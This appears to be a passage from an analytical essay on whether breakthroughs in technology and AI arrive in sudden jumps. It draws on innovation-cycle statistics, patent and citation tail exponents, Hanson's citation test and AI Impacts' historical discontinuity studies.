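The strongest claim of regularity after these corrections came from *Cycles in basic innovations* (de Groot and Franses, 2005), which used the merged series for all 213 years. De Groot and Franses fitted 66 Poisson regressions, each with a linear trend and one repeating wave of a different length, from 1 to 66 years. The fit was best at 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years, so they put all five waves into one model and concluded that innovations move in five cycles.

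Two of the five are not statistically significant even in that model. The p-values of the other three are too small because they were calculated as if those lengths had been chosen before anyone saw the data. A simple correction is to multiply each p-value by the number of lengths tried.

| Cycle length | Reported p-value | Multiplied by 66 (at most 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.0082 | 0.54 |
| 13 years | 0.112 | 1 |
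| 24 years | 0.0046 | 0.30 |
| 34 years | 0.341 | 1 |
| 61 years | 0.0001 | 0.007 |

The correction is somewhat too strict, since waves of 60 and 61 years are hardly separate tests, but the 61-year cycle passes anyway. However, de Groot and Franses used a pure Poisson model, in which any extra variance counts as evidence of cycles. If the variance were one and a half times the mean, the p-value for the 61-year cycle would be about 0.002, or 0.14 after the correction. The 213 years of data also cover only three and a half such cycles, and a wave that slow can easily fit a curved trend, which Silverberg and Verspagen found and de Groot and Franses left out.

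Before 1850, low points in innovation match low points in the economy's long wave. From 1883, peaks in innovation match the wave's low points instead, and de Groot and Franses say they cannot tell which pattern will hold in future. They also remark that the cycle lengths are close to Fibonacci numbers, but they want more evidence before drawing conclusions from this.

The trend is on firmer ground than the cycles. Without the cycles, the expected number of innovations in a year is

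exp(−1.222 + 0.0105 *t*),

where *t* is 1 in 1764 and 213 in 1976. That gives 0.3 innovations a year at the start, when about three years in four would have none, and 2.8 a year at the end. The rate grows by about 1% a year and doubles every 66 years. This is growth per calendar year. US research employment grew by about 4.6% a year in the four decades that Kortum studied, so the number of basic innovations per researcher was probably falling.

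If the same trend had continued to 2026, there would now be 4.7 basic innovations a year. There would have been about 180 between 1977 and 2026, compared with about 235 in the previous 213 years. Starting from the same 2.8 in 1976, Silverberg and Lehnert's range of 0.5% to 1% growth gives between 3.5 and 4.5 a year in 2026, and a curved trend could give a figure well outside that range.

Nobody can check any of these numbers, because no comparable list reaches 2026. Haustein and Neuwirth (2006) deposited their time series in a public archive, so the older years are easy to retest, but testing the recent ones requires a new list. An economist who extended a different series of major inventions stopped at 2000, because there were so many candidates from the 1990s onward that the risk of missing an important one was too great. Kleinknecht had the same problem with the 1960s, and warned that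 people can often tell major innovations from minor ones only in retrospect.

A new compiler would also apply a different threshold for what counts as a major innovation. Haustein and Neuwirth list 28% more innovations for 1800–1968 than Mensch does, which is as much as the trend adds in 23 years. Even a perfect list for 2026 alone would be weak evidence about the underlying rate, since a Poisson process with an average of 4.7 innovations a year produces between two and eight in about 90% of years.

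### Contagion or a changing rate

Random clusters of innovations could come from a varying rate or from a self-exciting process, in which one innovation makes others more likely. *Negative binomial regression*, a statistics tutorial, calls the second process contagion. Haustein and Neuwirth favoured contagion. In their account, the spinning machine led to mechanical weaving and then to better bleaching, printing and dyeing, while demand for machinery increased the need for iron, and making iron increased the need for coal.

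The two explanations can produce exactly the same distribution of counts. In one case, each decade has its own constant rate, drawn at random from a gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive numbers) with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. In the other, every decade starts at a rate of 1.62 innovations per decade, and each innovation raises the rate by 0.41 until the decade ends. Both processes give an average of two innovations per decade and a variance of three, with no innovations in 20% of decades and five or more in 9%. Because both lead to the same negative binomial distribution, no test on the decade totals could tell them apart, however many decades there were.

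The dates within each decade would help a little. With a constant rate, the two halves of a decade have the same number of innovations on average. With contagion, about 45% come in the first half and 55% in the second. Distinguishing this split from chance would take about 400 innovations, but the whole series to 1976 has only about 235. Also, nobody knows when each cluster in real history began.

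Silverberg and Verspagen's test for persistence is better evidence, because contagion lasting a few years should make busy years follow one another. They found no such effect. But contagion could still work over longer and less regular delays. If one innovation inspires an invention that reaches the market after 30 years on average, give or take 26, the follow-ups would be spread so thinly that they would barely be visible in annual counts.

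The lists also combine innovations from all fields. Silverberg points out that Schumpeter expected a radical innovation to set off imitations and related improvements, and never claimed that unrelated radical innovations would cluster. Most tests have looked for clusters of unrelated radical innovations. The economic historian Carlota Perez wrote about technological systems, such as the electrical innovations between the 1870s and 1900. Contagion within one of these systems could be strong but hard to see in a worldwide total.

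None of the lists contain the data needed to separate the explanations. The most useful data would be a record of which innovations technically depended on which earlier ones, together with yearly figures for research funding and the number of researchers. If innovations became more frequent after a breakthrough only in the fields that depend on it, this would point to contagion. If unrelated fields became busier at the same time, a common cause such as funding would be more likely. Accidental breakthroughs would be the best test cases, since a boom in funding could not have produced both the breakthrough and its successors.

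This problem is easier in medicine because doctors can follow thousands of patients, whereas there is only one history of technology to study. Rockhold and Kilpatrick developed methods for distinguishing the processes behind a negative binomial distribution. One application is the number of illnesses a patient has in a year. A patient may have many because of existing poor health, or because each illness weakens the patient for the next.

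### Dating the next cluster

Some of the compilers tried to forecast the next cluster. Haustein and Neuwirth expected an upswing from microelectronics and telecommunications that might peak in 1985, and Kleinknecht expected radical innovations to surge in the 1980s and 1990s. The 61-year cycle that de Groot and Franses found would have peaked again in 2002 and would now be falling towards a low point around 2032. All these dates depend on innovations following a regular cycle, but Silverberg and Verspagen found no such cycle.

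If AI breakthroughs cluster in the same random way, some periods will be crowded and others empty, but past dates will not show when the next crowded or empty period will start. A forecaster can still allow for clustering by widening the forecast's range. For example, someone who expects two AI breakthroughs of a stated size in the next decade could use the negative binomial model above, which gives a higher probability than a Poisson process to both zero breakthroughs and five or more.

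That range depends on AI being like the technologies on the lists. The lack of persistence is some evidence against strong contagion between breakthroughs in general, but it is weak evidence about a loop in which AI speeds up its own development. The locomotive made it cheaper to move coal and iron, and the computer made calculation faster, but nothing on the lists to 1976 could do a researcher's job.

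## Patents and citations as measures of breakthrough size

Patents and scientific papers are more useful for studying breakthrough size than unweighted lists of basic innovations, which are of little use. There are millions of patents and papers, and many come with a number related to their importance, such as the money a patent earned or how often later documents cited it. With enough of these numbers, a researcher can estimate the tail exponent of the size distribution. Hanson thinks the same kind of data could show whether AI research is lumpier than other research.

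### What the numbers measure

Patents cite earlier patents that the inventor or an examiner considers relevant, so a patent with many later citations has probably influenced other work. But the US patent office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent received its first recorded citation in 1956. By 2018 it had ten, while a patent for a way of swinging on a swing, granted to a five-year-old in 2002, had eleven, some of them from patents on DNA-binding proteins. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) gives both examples and reports that examiners inserted many of the citations to the swing patent.

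A patent's earnings measure its value to the owner, which can be large even for a minor advance if the patent keeps competitors out of a market. Neither earnings nor citations cover an advance that a firm keeps secret. Several patents may protect a single drug, so counting patents gives a different distribution of sizes from counting drugs.

### How unequal the returns are

Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, compared eight data sets on what innovations earned. The largest covers 772 German inventions with patent applications from 1977. Their owners had paid DM 16,075 in renewal fees to keep each patent in force until 1995, so the sample leaves out most of the worthless ones. For each data set, Scherer and colleagues calculated the top 10%'s share of the total value and estimated a tail exponent from roughly the most valuable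 quarter.

| Sample | Observations | Share of the top 10% | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| German inventions, patents filed 1977 | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| US inventions, German patents filed 1977 | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard's licensed patents, royalties 1977–1995 | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Six US universities' patents, yearly royalties 1991–1994 | 350–466 | 92–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-ups funded by venture capital (two samples) | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% | 0.97 and 0.90 |
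| High-technology firms up to 13 years after flotation | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs of 1980–1984 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with Hanson's statement that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances. Among the innovations that researchers have been able to price, a small minority accounts for most of the monetary value. Hanson could fairly answer that the samples omit the many improvements that nobody patents, and that even a very profitable patent is small compared with a whole industry.

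However, the skew may come from luck in the market rather than from the technology. Scherer and colleagues followed 53 high-technology companies on the stock market, and the exponent for the top 13 fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995. A $1,000 investment in Adobe grew to about $77,600, while most companies stayed near the bottom of the range. They then simulated 100 companies that started with equal value and gained or lost value at random each month, by about as much as the real ones did. The top ten companies had 31% of the total value after two years and 67% after ten, so chance was enough to produce most of the inequality.

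Scherer and colleagues also simulated races between firms to develop a product. The results came close to the real data only in some runs that began with very unequal market opportunities. Returns therefore reflect market size and later luck as well as the size of the technical step, and their tail exponent probably makes technical progress look lumpier than it is.

### Estimating a tail exponent

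The standard method of estimating the exponent uses only the values above a chosen cutoff. The researcher divides each value by the cutoff, takes the natural logarithm of each result, and averages the logarithms. The estimated exponent is one divided by that average. Suppose five advances exceed the cutoff by factors of 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 10. Their logarithms average 0.94, so the estimated exponent is 1.07. Without the largest advance, it would be 1.68. The standard error is the exponent divided by the square root of the number of observations, which is 0.48 for all five advances and would be about 0.05 with 500 observations.

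By this formula, the exponent of 1.36 for the drugs of the early 1980s, which rests on 17 observations, would have a standard error of 0.33. The true value could easily be below one. Scherer and colleagues used a different method, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of value and rank. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tested such methods on artificial data with a known exponent of 1.5. Lines fitted to a histogram gave 0.2 to 0.5, which is badly wrong, but a line fitted to ranked continuous data gave 1.49. (Clauset and colleagues quote the exponent of the density curve, so the figures here are theirs minus one.)

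The choice of cutoff can matter more than the formula. A cutoff that is too low includes ordinary values that don't follow a power law, and one that is too high leaves few observations. Clauset and colleagues choose the cutoff that makes the data above it fit a power law most closely. Their method works well with about 1,000 or more observations in that range, but the largest tail in the table above has 285.

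### Lognormal or power law

Breakthrough sizes may instead follow a lognormal distribution, the main alternative to a power law, in which the logarithm of size follows a normal curve. A lognormal arises when many independent factors multiply, as in the simulated stock market. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the chance of exceeding a given size falls in a straight line under a power law and in a slowly steepening curve under a lognormal. The two look almost the same over the short range that a few hundred observations cover.

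Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, found that citations to scientific papers roughly follow a lognormal whose logarithm has a variance of 1.3. Fitting a power law to this lognormal by the standard method would give an exponent of 1.9 for the top tenth of papers, 2.6 for the top hundredth and 3.2 for the top thousandth. An exponent that rises with the cutoff is a sign of a lognormal, but seeing the rise clearly takes a lot of data.

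Clauset and colleagues tested 24 data sets that people had believed to follow power laws, and could rule out a lognormal for only one, the sizes of files sent over the web. Another data set covered citations to 415,229 papers from 1981. A power law with an exponent of 2.16 fitted the 3,455 papers with at least 160 citations, but a lognormal fitted them about equally well.

The choice between a lognormal and a power law matters most for events rarer than any in the data. In the lognormal above, one paper in a hundred gets more than 7.4 times the average number of citations. If the tail beyond that point instead follows a power law with exponent 2.6, one paper in ten thousand exceeds 44 times the average, compared with 36 under the lognormal. One in a million exceeds 260 times the average under the power law and 118 under the lognormal. The two curves therefore give very different odds of an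 unusually large advance in AI, even if both fit past data.

Researchers disagree about which distribution best describes the size of innovations. Scherer and colleagues found that the lognormal usually fits best. *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* compared the lognormal with two alternatives, including a power law, and found that it also best fits the values of the most valuable German patents. Silverberg and Verspagen agree that the distributions resemble a lognormal overall but argue that their tails are heavier than a lognormal's.

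### Citations and money give different exponents

Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, used extreme value statistics, which deal only with the largest observations. They studied citations in two large sets of patents, from the European and US patent offices, and in a small set on CT scanners. They measured monetary value using Harvard's licence revenues and the values that Dutch and British patent owners put on their own patents. For most of the data, they applied the standard method above and let the data determine the cutoff. The tail exponent was between 3 and 5 for citations and between about 0.6 and 1 for monetary value. The citation exponent hardly changed over time, though it was lower in the US data than in the European data.

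If patents ranked in the same order by citations and by value, an exponent of 4 for citations and 0.7 for money would mean that value rises with nearly the sixth power of citations, so a patent with twice as many citations would be worth about 50 times as much. Kortum's estimates of the exponent for productivity are higher still, above ten. The exponent depends on the unit of size, and nobody knows which unit best matches a gain in AI capability.

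Low exponents also make averages unreliable. A sample's average normally stabilizes as the sample grows, because no single value has much effect on it. With an exponent of one or less, the distribution has no finite average, and the largest value grows along with the sum of all the others. At 0.7, the total averages only about 3.3 times the largest value, however many innovations there are, and a sample ten times larger typically has an average 2.7 times higher. With exponents this low, the average value of past breakthroughs would depend mainly on how many were sampled.

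If the exponent is between one and two, the distribution has a finite mean, but the sample average converges to it slowly. At an exponent of 1.2, halving the typical error takes about 64 times as much data, compared with four times at an exponent of 3. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, conclude that even funding a large number of projects does not remove much of the uncertainty about the total return. They advise funders to judge a programme by its few big successes and to tolerate many failures.

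### Finding breakthroughs in the text of patents

Kelly and colleagues compare the wording of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010 instead of using citations. Two patents count as similar if they share distinctive words. Similarity measures normally give little weight to common phrases. This would penalise a pioneer such as Nikola Tesla, whose 1888 motor patent was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which later became common. Kelly and colleagues therefore weight each phrase by how rare it was before the earlier of the two patents.

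Kelly and colleagues give a patent a high score if it is unlike the patents of the previous five years but similar to those of the next ten. They subtract the average score for each year of issue and call the top 10% of all patents breakthroughs. Several hundred thousand patents pass this very low threshold, compared with about 235 basic innovations in the series that ends in 1976. Jones's count of breakthrough patents uses this method.

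To check the scores, Kelly and colleagues compiled about 250 historically important patents, from the telegraph to Google's PageRank. On average, these ranked above 74% of all patents by text and 54% by citations, even though the citation counts covered a much longer period. Most of the gap came from comparing patents of different ages. After adjusting for year of issue, the figures were 78% by text and 75% by citations. The text method also badly underrates some breakthroughs, ranking pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

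Breakthroughs per person rose in three waves. The first, from 1870 to 1880, included the telephone and electric lighting. The second, from 1920 to 1935, was strongest in chemicals and plastics, and the third began in 1985 with computing, genetics and telecommunications. These waves last much longer than the clusters in the lists of basic innovations. The third may partly reflect changes in patenting habits, because total patents per person also rose steeply after 1980 and software patents became common. A wave is hard to recognise while it is happening, because a patent's full score can't be calculated without ten years of later patents.

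*Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (Park and Magee, 2016) tests five measures for identifying breakthroughs in patent citation networks. It defines a "discontinuity" as a break in knowledge, where a patent combines previously separate lines of work and becomes the basis for much of what follows. The tests used artificial citation networks, each with one planted discontinuity. The best measure multiplies a patent's lasting influence, traced through chains of citations, by a score for how many major lines of work meet in it. It ranked the planted patent among the top three in 96–99% of simulations.

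That success is partly built in, because Park and Magee designed the planted patent to have the two properties that the measure combines. A test on real magnetic storage patents is more convincing. The measure gave high ranks to three patents that earlier studies had linked to a major advance, a giant magnetoresistance sensor that reads data from hard disks. But Park and Magee doubt that such breaks in knowledge show up as jumps in performance. They found no statistically reliable case of such a jump in earlier research, and argue that some apparent jumps come from missing data points in fields that were improving quickly anyway. If they are right, even a perfect method for finding breakthrough patents would reveal little about sudden gains in capability.

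### Hanson's citation test

Hanson assumes that larger advances attract more citations, so a field where progress comes in larger lumps should have a more unequal distribution of citations. Average citations per paper vary greatly between fields, but once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, the distributions for most fields look nearly the same. Hanson infers that most fields are about equally lumpy. If machine learning were an exception, even only in recent years, its distribution should stand out. In his post on Overcoming Bias, he predicted that it would not, and said that an unusually unequal distribution could change his mind.

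The similarity of citation distributions across fields is well documented but far from perfect. Radicchi and colleagues compared 14 fields and estimated lognormal variances from 1.0 to 1.8. At those extremes, the top 1% of papers would get about 9% and 16% of all citations. The only computer science field was cybernetics, with 704 papers and a variance of 1.3.

Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, ran a larger test on 184 fields. If all fields had the same citation curve after adjusting for their averages, about 10% of the papers in each field would be among the top 10% overall. The actual share ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in research on paper and wood. It was more than a tenth away from the expected value in 55 fields, while chance would produce about 13 such fields. Leaving out uncited papers reduced the 55 to 23. The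 differences were much larger when Waltman and colleagues counted citations over only three years, which is a problem for testing the newest AI research. *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020) found instead that the curves match early on and separate later, especially in the tails.

A deeper problem with Hanson's test is that citation inequality may not reflect how lumpy a field's advances are. He quotes a model in which a paper's chance of a new citation rises with the number it already has. If this effect produces most of the inequality, fields will have similar curves whether their advances are lumpy or not. Hanson recognised a version of this problem in a later addition to his post, where he noted that citations might depend only on an advance's rank within its field, which would give every field the same distribution. He thought this unlikely and wanted clear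 evidence that lumpiness varies between fields. The returns data provide a little. The top tenth of new drugs earned about half of the total and the top tenth of university patents earned over 90%, though drugs and patents are different units.

### Recent evidence from AI papers and patents

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, measured citation inequality among 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and close to 1 if one paper has them all. After 2017, the year of the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), the coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 and then fell slightly. For comparison, a lognormal with a variance of 1.3 has a Gini coefficient of 0.58, and the most unequal of the 14 fields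 in Radicchi's study would have about 0.66.

This looks like evidence against Hanson's prediction, since computer science seems to have gone from a typical level of inequality to an unusually high one. The comparison is rough, because the two teams counted citations differently and the new figures cover all of computer science. More unequal citations also need not mean larger advances. Of the researchers who changed subfield, 54% moved into AI, and many people working on one approach will cite the same few papers. Inequality also rises if many more papers get almost no citations. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) found a growing share of such papers at some language-processing conferences after 2022. At ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, the most cited papers stood out most between 2014 and 2017 and less after 2020. Academic impact also varies within AI. *Horizontal and Longitudinal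 Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that computer vision had the greatest impact of the five subfields it compared.

Lu and colleagues also counted new ideas, treating a noun as a new idea the first time it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years. The share of new ideas rose sharply after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, and again after the Transformer, and declined after each rise. This pattern resembles a self-exciting process. Lu and colleagues conclude that bigger breakthroughs use up the variety of ideas that the next one needs. But they have only two completed cycles, and a falling share of new nouns does not mean that capability is falling.

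Another measure, the disruption index, is high if later works cite a paper without also citing the papers it built on. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists a study of 50.9 million papers in which the average index fell from 0.134 in 1945 to 0.001 in 2016. It also lists a thesis that found a recent decline for AI papers, and a study in which economics papers that used machine learning were more disruptive than others. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) cites a study by Cao and Cai that found a decline over two decades in nearly all categories of AI patents. Most of these findings are about averages, and a field's average can fall because it produces thousands of routine papers, even if its few largest advances stay as large as ever.

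None of these measures shows how much an advance improves what an AI system can do. A reader of Hanson's post gave the example of the first atomic bomb. Each of many separate improvements added nothing to the yield on its own, but together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. Citation counts would spread the credit across these improvements and show many moderate advances instead of one jump in yield. Similarly, in Silverberg and Verspagen's grid, a small discovery can have a large effect if it supplies a missing link.

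Secrecy makes the problem worse for recent AI. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, architecture and training method, so nobody could cite those advances individually. Companies have the strongest reason to hide the advances that put them furthest ahead, which would remove the largest advances from the citation record and make AI progress look less lumpy than it is. Hanson also lists long secrecy among the conditions for a single team to leap ahead, so citation data are least reliable in that case.

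## Historical cases of sudden jumps in technology

Performance records show how much an advance improved a technology, which citation counts don't. AI Impacts collected historical records of Atlantic crossing speeds, building heights, explosive power and similar measures, and searched them for jumps. It wanted to estimate how often large jumps occur in technology generally, and to use that base rate as a starting point for estimates about AI.

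### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers gathered about 90 suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly, partly by offering a bounty and partly by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then looked for a metric with historical data for each technology, such as the pounds of cotton a worker could gin in a day, and dropped many suggestions because they found no data. They also avoided metrics that nobody cares about (their example is the number of live fish in Times Square) and metrics that someone had constructed to contain a jump.

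At each new record, the researchers estimated how fast the metric had been improving. They assumed either linear progress, which adds the same amount every year, or exponential progress, which adds the same percentage, and judged by eye which one fitted. They then converted the gain into years of progress at the earlier rate, and called a discontinuity moderate if it exceeded 10 years and large if it exceeded 100. Finally, a researcher labelled the discontinuity "robust" if they judged that the new point clearly departed from an established trend. When the earlier records are sparse or noisy, a new record can be a century ahead of the best guess without being very surprising.

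The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was a sudden jump in the speed of crossing. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* takes earlier record speeds from Wikipedia's list of holders of the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest passenger liner in regular service. The record rose from 11.0 knots in 1841 to 26.1 knots in 1909, or 0.22 knots a year. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at an average of 106 knots. The gain of 80 knots equals 361 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the nearly ten years since the last record gives a discontinuity of 351 years.

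If the trend is modeled as exponential, the same liners were getting 1.3% faster each year. At that rate, reaching 106 knots would have taken 111 years, which makes the discontinuity 101 years, just enough to count as large.

The choice of curve matters at least as much for some of the other nine events that AI Impacts judged both large and robust. The last column of the table shows every jump recalculated from the project's data using an exponential trend.

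| Event | Metric | Reported jump (years) | Jump on an exponential trend (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | 8,510 | 8,510 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 | About 200 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message | 1,335 | 12 |
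| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | 61 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | 351 | 101 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 | 54 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | About 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | 28 |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | 34 |

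Five of the ten jumps fall below a century of progress when measured against an exponential trend. The researchers thought a straight line fitted those five better, so the lower figures don't make them errors. The figure for the second cable is also unfairly low, because the exponential trend includes the leap the first cable made eight years earlier. But the number of "large" historical jumps clearly depends a lot on judgements about the shape of a few old trends.

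The *Great Eastern*, a steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. AI Impacts compared it with Royal Navy ships, whose size had been growing along something close to a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent check by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, put the discontinuity at about 40 years because a longer ship did not appear until 1899. That figure measures how long later ships took to catch up, while an estimate of 400 years measures how far the *Great Eastern* was above the earlier trend.

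Sempere also studied the time needed to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of trend if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if it is measured in halvings of the travel time. Halvings seem the better measure here, because a trend that saved the same number of hours each year would soon have reached negative travel times.

### How often jumps occurred

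The project covered 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, 39 of them larger than a century. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the 14, under three definitions of the tallest structure, and the *Great Eastern* and the 1919 flight account for two each.

Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts examined (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. Some areas include more than one trend, and counting by area instead gives nine of 21 (43%). AI Impacts treats the 32% as a loose upper bound for technology in general because it looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. However, a few trends cover only short periods, so they may have jumped at other times.

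Large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of total progress in an average trend. The rest came from smaller or less clear advances, even though the sample was chosen for its jumps, which is fairly good evidence for Hanson's view that most progress comes from many small steps. AI Impacts had earlier described the base rate of large discontinuities as extremely low, but Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that they were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

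A technology's fame was a poor predictor of whether it made a sudden jump. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in US syphilis deaths, partly because an earlier drug already worked about as well, although it was far more unpleasant to take. Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of trend. Two obscure earlier gins look like much bigger jumps, but missing data could explain the apparent jumps.

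Jumps were most common in metrics that were not the main goal of an activity. The 16 trends about features of products, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. None of the six trends about a product's overall performance had a large one. Grace uses the Paris Gun, which Germany fired at Paris from 75 miles away in 1918, to suggest an explanation. The gun had a small payload and was only accurate enough to hit a city, but Germany wanted to frighten the Parisians. Engineers may have known for years how to fire a shell 25 miles up but had no reason to do it. When nobody is trying to maximise a metric, one person with money and an unusual goal can set a record far above the trend. The ship *Great Eastern* seems to be another such case, as it never filled its holds and lost money for years.

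How far this applies to AI depends on the metric. Developers work very hard to improve their systems' general abilities, so those abilities should behave more like overall performance than like ship size. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant considered whether AI might still resemble big ships and buildings, since much of its progress may come from scaling up existing designs. They thought this unlikely because dangerous AI capabilities are much more valuable than a building's height.

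### Thresholds

Two of the ten jumps came from steady progress that did not show in the record until the new technology passed a threshold. Aircraft improved in many small steps from 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' first aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But aircraft then improved faster than ships for 16 years before one could fly far enough to set a record.

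An intercontinental ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach a high speed early on to cross an ocean. If air resistance and the Earth's curvature are ignored, a projectile launched at 45 degrees with speed *v* travels a distance of *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, it needs a speed of about 5 kilometres a second, or about 7,000 knots horizontally. The record in AI Impacts' data was 288 knots, set by an airliner in 1945. A missile that could only just cross the Atlantic in 1957 would therefore have been about 360 years ahead of the linear trend.

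AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the first successful missile, the Soviet R-7, flew at about 10,000 knots. To be less than a century ahead of the earlier trend, it would have to have flown slower than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have landed within 300 kilometres.

A jump of this kind occurs only if the new technology improves faster than the old one and some other requirement keeps it out of the record until it is far ahead. Missiles visibly met both conditions. Anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted a sudden jump once rockets had enough range, though probably not the exact year.

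This mechanism is a partial exception to Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version of a technology comes first and has nearly the same effect. A missile with nine tenths of the necessary range cannot reach the other side of the ocean. But weaker missiles did come first, including the V-2 rockets that Germany used over shorter distances in the Second World War. People who followed rocket range had plenty of warning that Atlantic crossings would become much faster, but the speed of earlier crossings alone gave very little.

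AI Impacts discusses a similar argument about AI. A self-driving car must be good enough at every part of driving before it can replace a human driver. By then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cyclists' safety could improve suddenly. AI Impacts doubts that this makes AI special, because new processes often replace old ones and large jumps are still rare. It adds that people can usually work alongside a new technology before it replaces them. This second point is weaker where the law or the task rules out a partly capable system, as the width of the ocean ruled out early aircraft for ocean crossings.

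### Changes of pace after a jump

Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those trends a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. For instance, the record for the highest superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. The highest intensity of artificial light grew by about half a percent a year until around 1943 and by an average of 90% a year over the next 65 years. If the pattern holds in general, forecasters should expect further fast progress after a jump.

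Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it. Some of the overlap is probably automatic, because when a curve bends sharply upwards, the first points after the bend lie far above the old trend and so look like jumps. The researchers also judged both the jumps and the changes of pace by eye from the same data.

Some sudden jumps in size were followed by long periods without a new record. Egyptian builders went from a 62.5-metre pyramid to one of 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. The *Great Eastern* was followed by about 40 years without a larger ship. Both projects were very expensive, and few people had reason to repeat them.

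In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a later AI Impacts post, Korzekwa (2022) found that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value and that rapid improvement follows, though he had not rigorously checked how widely this holds. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, for example, took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. A ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The second cable, eight years later, sent a short message about 78 times as fast, so the first jump was an early warning of a larger one.

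### Chess and image recognition

Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither had a large jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. Between 1984 and 2018, the best program's rating was never as much as ten years ahead of a linear trend. The biggest jump put it four years ahead in 2008, when the association added Rybka, a strong new program, and faster computers at about the same time. The ratings cover only ordinary computers, so they exclude IBM's Deep Blue, the special-purpose machine that beat the world champion in 1997.

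In the ImageNet competition, programs labelled photographs, and the best entry was wrong 28.2% of the time in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet cut the error rate to 16.4% in 2012 and led much of the field to switch to neural networks. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures this jump as three years of progress at the earlier pace using the raw error rate, four using its logarithm and six using its reciprocal.

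This is weak evidence that AlexNet was an ordinary advance. The trend before it consists of only two points, a year apart. Even a program that made no mistakes in 2012 would also have been slightly less than ten years ahead of trend, so no result measured by raw error rate could have counted as even a moderate discontinuity.

Many AI metrics would have the same problem. A metric that doubles every year would have to grow by a factor of about 10^30 to jump a century ahead, and a test score with a maximum of 100% often has no room for even a decade of progress. Yet a two-year jump in AI at today's pace could matter more than a 100-year jump in cathedral height. Forecasters studying AI should therefore choose a threshold in years that suits the speed of the field.

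### A yearly rate or a rate per record

AI Impacts gives the frequency of jumps both per year and per new data point, and a forecast can depend heavily on which is used. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which would give an AI metric about a 1% chance of one in a decade. However, 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. At that rate, an AI metric that gets 20 new records a year would have about a 25% chance (1 − 0.986^20) of at least one jump in a year and a 94% chance over a decade.

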